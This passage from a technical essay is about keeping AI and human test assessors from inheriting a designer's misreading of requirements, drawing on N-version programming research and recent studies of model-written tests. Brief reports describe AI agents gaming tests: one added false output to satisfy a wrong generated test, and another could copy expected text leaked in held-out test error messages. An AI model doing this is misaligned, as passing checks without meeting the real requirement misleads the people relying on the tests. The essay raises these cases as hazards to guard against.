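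Knight and Leveson concluded that the designs were practically identical, so it was no surprise that comparing them revealed few identical faults. They added that the UCLA group had published no failure rates for these programs. Without those rates, nobody could tell how often the programs would have failed together.

Avizienis agreed in principle that a specification should define completely what a program must do and leave open how it does it. The two sides disagreed about whether his group's specification did this.

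The part of the dispute that helps someone clarify a requirement is the distinction between what a program must do and how it does it. "Values of 80 bar or less do not change the count" describes behaviour, and it rules out misreadings while leaving programmers free to choose a method. "Keep the count in memory and set it to zero when the program starts" describes a method, and it would make every version lose a count of two high values after a power cut. An assessor who expected the same method might well approve that.

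Clarifying a requirement is not always easy to separate from suggesting how to meet it. The NASA specification had 42 pages of main text and 24 pages of appendices, some of which outlined mathematical methods for students who lacked the background. When students asked about these methods, the coordinators replied that they were optional. Lauterbach calls this a compromise between diversity and giving the students enough information.

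Neither side had an experiment that isolated the effect of detail in the specification. In such an experiment, teams would program the same task from two specifications, one with the algorithms and one without, and the experimenters would count the joint failures under each. Bishop thought that compulsory comparison points could reduce diversity but was unsure by how much.

The question has come up again with coding agents. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (2026) argues for choosing the form of specification most likely to produce correct code. He thinks people and machines need the same kinds and amounts of detail. That is plausible for detail about behaviour, but nobody has shown that the same wording misleads both.

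### Whether questions help AI agents

The gains from letting AI agents ask questions vary widely. In SWE-Clar, the test built from freelance software jobs, missing requirements lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate, and asking a simulated client questions recovered about 62% of that loss. In the CONTRA study, the tool for selecting questions raised GPT-5.5's success rate by only about two percentage points, but the model already passed most of the tasks without the tool, so there was less to gain.

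The SWE-Clar client's answers helped the agent so much that the client must have had access to requirements the agent had not seen. The result therefore supports asking someone who knows the intent, but it does not support letting a second model guess.

Both studies also scored the program written by the agent that asked the questions, and did not test whether an assessor given the same answers would read the requirement correctly. In Jia and colleagues' work on automatic rewording, a model's edits helped that model much more than they helped other models. The assessor's model may therefore still misread a clause that the designer's model now understands, so the new wording needs to be tested on each model separately.

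## Setting up an assessment that does not inherit the designer's reading

Clarification only helps with the clauses that somebody thought to ask about. For the others, a buyer can still control what the assessor works from. The assessor can get the specification with the finished design, the specification alone, or a separate statement of what the system is for. For the valve, where the engineers meant any three high values and the designer wrote code for three in a row, the choice matters in this way:

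| The assessor works from | How the misreading gets in | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and finished code | The assessor sees the reset, finds it sensible and expects it | Expected outputs that the assessor wrote before seeing the code |
| Specification alone | The assessor also takes the clause to mean three in a row | A reader who takes the other meaning and tries 82, 81, 79, 83 |
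| Engineers' statement of intent | The engineers make a mistake, or somebody writes down their answer wrongly | A second engineer, or records of how the plant behaves |

Suppose 60% of readers misread the clause and the designer is one of them. An assessor who sees only the text accepts the error 60% of the time. If seeing the code leads half of the assessors who would otherwise have read the clause correctly to accept the error, acceptance rises to 80%. If the assessor works from an engineer's statement that has the same error 5% of the time, acceptance falls to 5%. The half and the 5% are invented, but recent experiments give some idea of how strongly the code influences an assessor.

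### Tests written after the code

Konstantinou and colleagues found that AI-written tests catch far fewer faults if the model has seen the faulty code. To remedy this, they had the models summarise the code first, reason step by step about the expected behaviour, or question and revise their own tests. Each method still caught 13 to 16 percentage points fewer faults than simply writing tests from the task description. Tests written from the task description ran more than 95% of the program's lines on average, whether or not the model had also seen the code, so high coverage does not show that an assessor has avoided the problem.

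Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often model-written tests require faulty behaviour. They took 318 faulty methods from open-source Java projects, each with a corrected version, and had 11 models write tests. A test that passes on the faulty version and fails on the corrected one requires the faulty behaviour. One method should have treated the text "abc" as equal to the same characters stored in a different type of object. The faulty code returned false, and a model that saw this code wrote a test requiring false.

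Most tests pass on both versions and so don't distinguish them. The table covers only tests that passed on one version and failed on the other, with counts averaged over the models:

| What the model saw | Tests expecting the fault | Tests exposing the fault | Share expecting the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 138 | 104 | 57% |
| Faulty code and a description derived from it | 146 | 122 | 55% |
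| Faulty code, with instructions to look for mistakes first | 174 | 138 | 56% |
| Only the surrounding code | 64 | 95 | 40% |
| Only a description derived from the faulty code | 113 | 187 | 38% |
| Only a description written after looking for mistakes | 87 | 230 | 28% |
| Corrected code | 16 | 304 | 5% |

When the models could see the faulty code, more than half of these tests passed only if the fault was present, and adding a description or a warning made little difference. Using a more capable assessor may not help either, because the models that wrote the most tests that exposed faults when given corrected code also tended to write the most tests that treated the fault as correct when given faulty code.

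An assessor who never sees the code can still pick up its faults from a description based on it. Zhao and colleagues inspected the descriptions that two models wrote after looking for mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the original fault in 48 of 318 descriptions (15%), and Qwen3-Coder-Plus kept it in 21%. Half of Gemini's 48 faulty descriptions led to at least one test that required the fault, compared with 7% of its other descriptions. A designer's comments, design notes or summary of changes could pass on a misreading in the same way, so it makes sense to withhold these too.

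An assessor needs the code to find some slips, such as a missing check for division by zero. In Sion and April's study, an assessor that saw correct code caught slightly more planted faults. A buyer can get some of both benefits by having the assessor write its expected outputs from the text first and storing them where neither the designer nor the assessor can change them. The assessor then sees the code and may add tests, but a person has to approve any change to a stored output. None of these experiments tested this order, so its value for catching misreadings is a guess.

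### Tests written from the text alone

An assessor that never sees the code can still arrive at the designer's misreading independently. Knight and Leveson expected this of people who construct test data, and the table gives some support for it in models. Some models saw only the surrounding code, without the faulty method's body or a description of it. Of their tests that distinguished the versions, 40% expected the faulty behaviour. Human programmers had made these faults, so people and models seem to have reached some of the same wrong behaviour separately. But some of the matches may be coincidences, since a method that returns only true or false has only one possible wrong answer.

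In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written from the text alone still missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers kept the hardest faulty program for each task. Many tests also triggered the faulty behaviour but did not detect it because their own expected output was wrong. The researchers did not count how often that wrong output matched the program's, so it is unclear how many of these misses came from shared misreading. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly found that taking expected outputs from the text helped, but that people still had to check them.

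Unclear text is not a good reason to show the assessor the code. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with three weakened versions of each task description. Tests written from the weakened text alone still caught 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written with the code in view. The comparison does not show how the models interpreted the details the weakened text left unclear.

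### When the acceptance test is wrong

If the designer has to satisfy an assessor, the assessor's errors can end up in the product. This happened in PODS, the reactor-protection project. Bishop reports that an incorrect acceptance test caused the same fault in all the original programs, so comparing the programs could not have revealed it.

The same thing happens with AI-written tests. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that wrote tests before the code. One test wrongly required a directory's own name to appear in the program's output. The program was correct, but the repair step added a false entry to satisfy the test, and the program then failed an outside test. Of 291 accepted repairs, 11 made programs worse while raising their scores on the generated tests. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) reports two cases where agents rebuilding an app copied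 measurement errors in the tests as if they were requirements. In both, the test's creators had apparently recorded a displayed value at the wrong moment.

A failed test should therefore raise the question of which side is wrong. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) has useful rules for a model that sorts such failures. The model first runs a reference program on the disputed input. It then decides whether the test is wrong, the specification contradicts the program, or the specification doesn't settle the matter. For either of the first two verdicts, it must quote the relevant sentence exactly, and the system discards the verdict if the quotation is not in the specification. On the valve clause, the model should find that "for three readings" doesn't settle the dispute. A buyer of a new system usually has no reference program, so at that point the question has to go to the engineers.

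Investigating every difference may also find more faults than voting. Bishop notes that in the PODS re-run any discrepancy led to an analysis of all three programs, and back-to-back testing found 31 of 33 faults. Two other experiments, which counted a fault as found only if a majority vote identified it, found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Bishop thinks the difference in procedure may partly explain the gap.

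### Writing two specifications

A more expensive arrangement gives the designer and the assessor separate specifications. In an early UCLA experiment, Kelly and Avizienis had programmers write 18 programs from specifications in English and two more formal notations, OBJ and PDL. Kelly and Avizienis reported 21 related faults. One person had written all three specifications, so Knight and Leveson called their independence "syntactic only". If that person had misunderstood the valve clause, all three documents would have had the same error.

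The programs failed on 27% of 100 test inputs on average, and groups of three failed on 20%. If each program had failed independently 27% of the time, a majority of three would have failed about 18% of the time, so the failures look close to independent. These figures are still weak evidence about the value of separate notations, because the programs failed so often that voting could not have helped much even if the failures were independent. Knight and Leveson also warn that the inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty.

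Ramamoorthy's group went further and had two specifications written independently in a formal language. Before anyone wrote the programs, it used mathematical techniques to check that the specifications agreed. For the valve, such a check would search for a sequence on which the two rules give different results. If one rule requires three highs in a row and the other requires any three highs, the check would find high, high, low, high, and the engineers could resolve the difference before any code exists.

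The check will miss a misreading that both authors share, which could easily happen if both work from the original valve sentence. They should therefore get the requirement from the engineers, preferably different ones. Ramamoorthy's group also assumed that its two programs were correct whenever their outputs agreed, according to Knight and Leveson, so it might not have noticed errors common to both.

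Besides the extra writing, the buyer has to deal with specifications that turn out not to be equivalent. One might require the valve to close as soon as the third high value arrives, and the other a tenth of a second later. The assessor would then reject good designs over a difference that nobody at the plant cares about. Bishop expected projects to use one good specification method in practice unless they could prove that several specifications were equivalent. Writing a second specification for only the most dangerous clauses would take much less work.

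Two equivalent specifications can both be wrong. Bishop warned that relying too much on diverse software could produce "high conformity to the wrong specification". Voas, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Reducing Uncertainty About Common-Mode Failures*, give the example of a reactor cooling system whose specification states the wrong trip temperature, so three separately written programs would all fail in the same way.

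Bishop's remedy is functional diversity, which means adding a second form of protection that works differently from the first. In the example of the vessel that is safe only up to 60 bar but specified for 80, a spring-loaded relief valve set from the manufacturer's rating would open in time whatever the software did. A statement of purpose can help an assessor in a similar way. An assessor that has the vessel's data sheet and the rule that pressure must never exceed the rated limit can find that 80 bar is too high.

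### Scenarios from users

Scenarios with expected results are an easier way to state intent separately from the specification. The buyer can take pressure records from past incidents and ask the plant's operators what the valve should have done in each. The best people to ask are those who did not write the specification, because they are less likely to repeat its author's assumptions. Recording their answers before they see any program's output also helps.

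AI models can draft scenarios, but a person has to confirm the expected outputs, because a scenario with an unchecked output from a model is just another reading of the same text. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 was the best of the models tested at writing valid test cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 also succeeded more than 75% of the time, which still leaves many drafts to correct.

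The buyer also has to decide whether the designer may see the engineers' answers. For a clause that 60% of readers misread, with an answer that is wrong 5% of the time:

| Who gets the answer | Both wrong | They differ | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer and assessor | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| Assessor only | 3% | 59% | 38% |

Keeping the answer from the designer slightly reduces joint errors but causes a dispute more than half the time. When the ambiguity is already known, it is usually better to put the rule in the specification for both sides and hold back some scenarios to test whether the designer understood the rule.

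Held-back scenarios are easy to leak. *Rebuild Dossier* reports that when a program failed a held-out test, the error message could include the exact text the test expected. An agent could copy that text into the program without understanding the requirement. Detailed failure messages should therefore go to a person first.

### Testing the assessor with planted misreadings

A buyer can measure how well an assessor catches misreadings by giving it designs that contain known ones. In the 1990s, Voas and Kassab developed a related method for N-version systems. It simulates a wrong instruction in a specification as follows:

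1. Run all the versions on an input and record the result of their vote.
2. Choose one instruction in the specification and find the code that carries it out in each version.
3. Change the value that this code computes in one version, for example by subtracting 30.
4. Make the same change in the other versions, so that 40 becomes 10 in one and 500 becomes 470 in another.
5. Run the versions again and see whether the vote changes.

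To simulate an ambiguity, they make the change in only some of the versions, as if only those teams had taken the other meaning.

Voas and Kassab tried the method for simulating wrong instructions on five student-written traffic-light programs. Eleven instructions and 510 inputs gave 5,610 cases. The unmodified programs had a majority result in 69% of these, and the simulated error changed the vote in 23% of the cases with a majority. Errors in the instruction for the eastbound red light caused the most failures, 164, partly because the test inputs used that instruction more often. A buyer could use such results to decide which clauses need the most careful checking.

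Their method finds where a specification error would do damage, but not whether a reader would make it or an assessor would notice it. Subtracting 30 is also unlike most misreadings, and the method could not easily simulate omissions. A test of the assessor can deal with these problems by using complete programs with plausible misreadings:

1. Collect clauses with known misreadings, preferably from unpublished specifications. Trial runs of the designer's model are a good source.
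2. For each clause, write a program that is correct except for one misreading. For an omission, use a natural default that the users don't want.
3. Run each program beside a correct one to confirm that their outputs differ on a realistic input. Voas and Kassab's simulated errors left most votes unchanged, and a planted misreading may have no effect either.
4. Mix in some correct programs, and give the assessor the same instructions and documents as in a real assessment.
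5. Count a catch only if the assessor's test fails on the planted program and passes on the correct one, or if its written objection identifies the wrong behaviour.

The correct programs are there because an assessor that rejects everything would catch every misreading. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports wrongly rejected programs alongside the bugs caught. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) examined cases in which AI reviewers made this error, judging that correct programs did not meet the requirements.

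Suppose an assessor gets 40 planted programs, each for a different clause, and catches 26, or 65%. Wilson's formula gives a confidence interval for a proportion p from n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

> (p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.65 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 50% to 78%. In the earlier example, a designer misread 20 of 1,000 requirements. This assessor would miss about 7 of those misreadings, or between 4 and 10 given the interval. If it also rejected 3 of 20 correct programs, its false alarm rate would be 15%, with an interval from 5% to 36%.

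The 40 programs should come from 40 different clauses because an assessor may read a clause the same way every time. If the buyer wrote four programs for each of ten clauses, and the assessor caught either all four or none for each clause, there would be only ten independent trials. A catch rate near 65% would then have an interval of about 35% to 86%.

A buyer who wants a minimum standard can use a simpler rule. If the assessor catches all the misreadings in 14 clauses, the buyer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 80% of misreadings like these. For the same confidence that it catches at least 90%, the assessor has to catch all the misreadings in 29 clauses.

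The result also depends on which misreadings the buyer plants. In the invented valve test, the designer read the clause as "three in a row" 16 times and as "three of the last five" once. Suppose an assessor catches the common misreading 30% of the time and the rare one 90% of the time. If the buyer plants equal numbers of each, the overall catch rate is 60%, but it falls to 34% when weighted by how often the designer makes each misreading.
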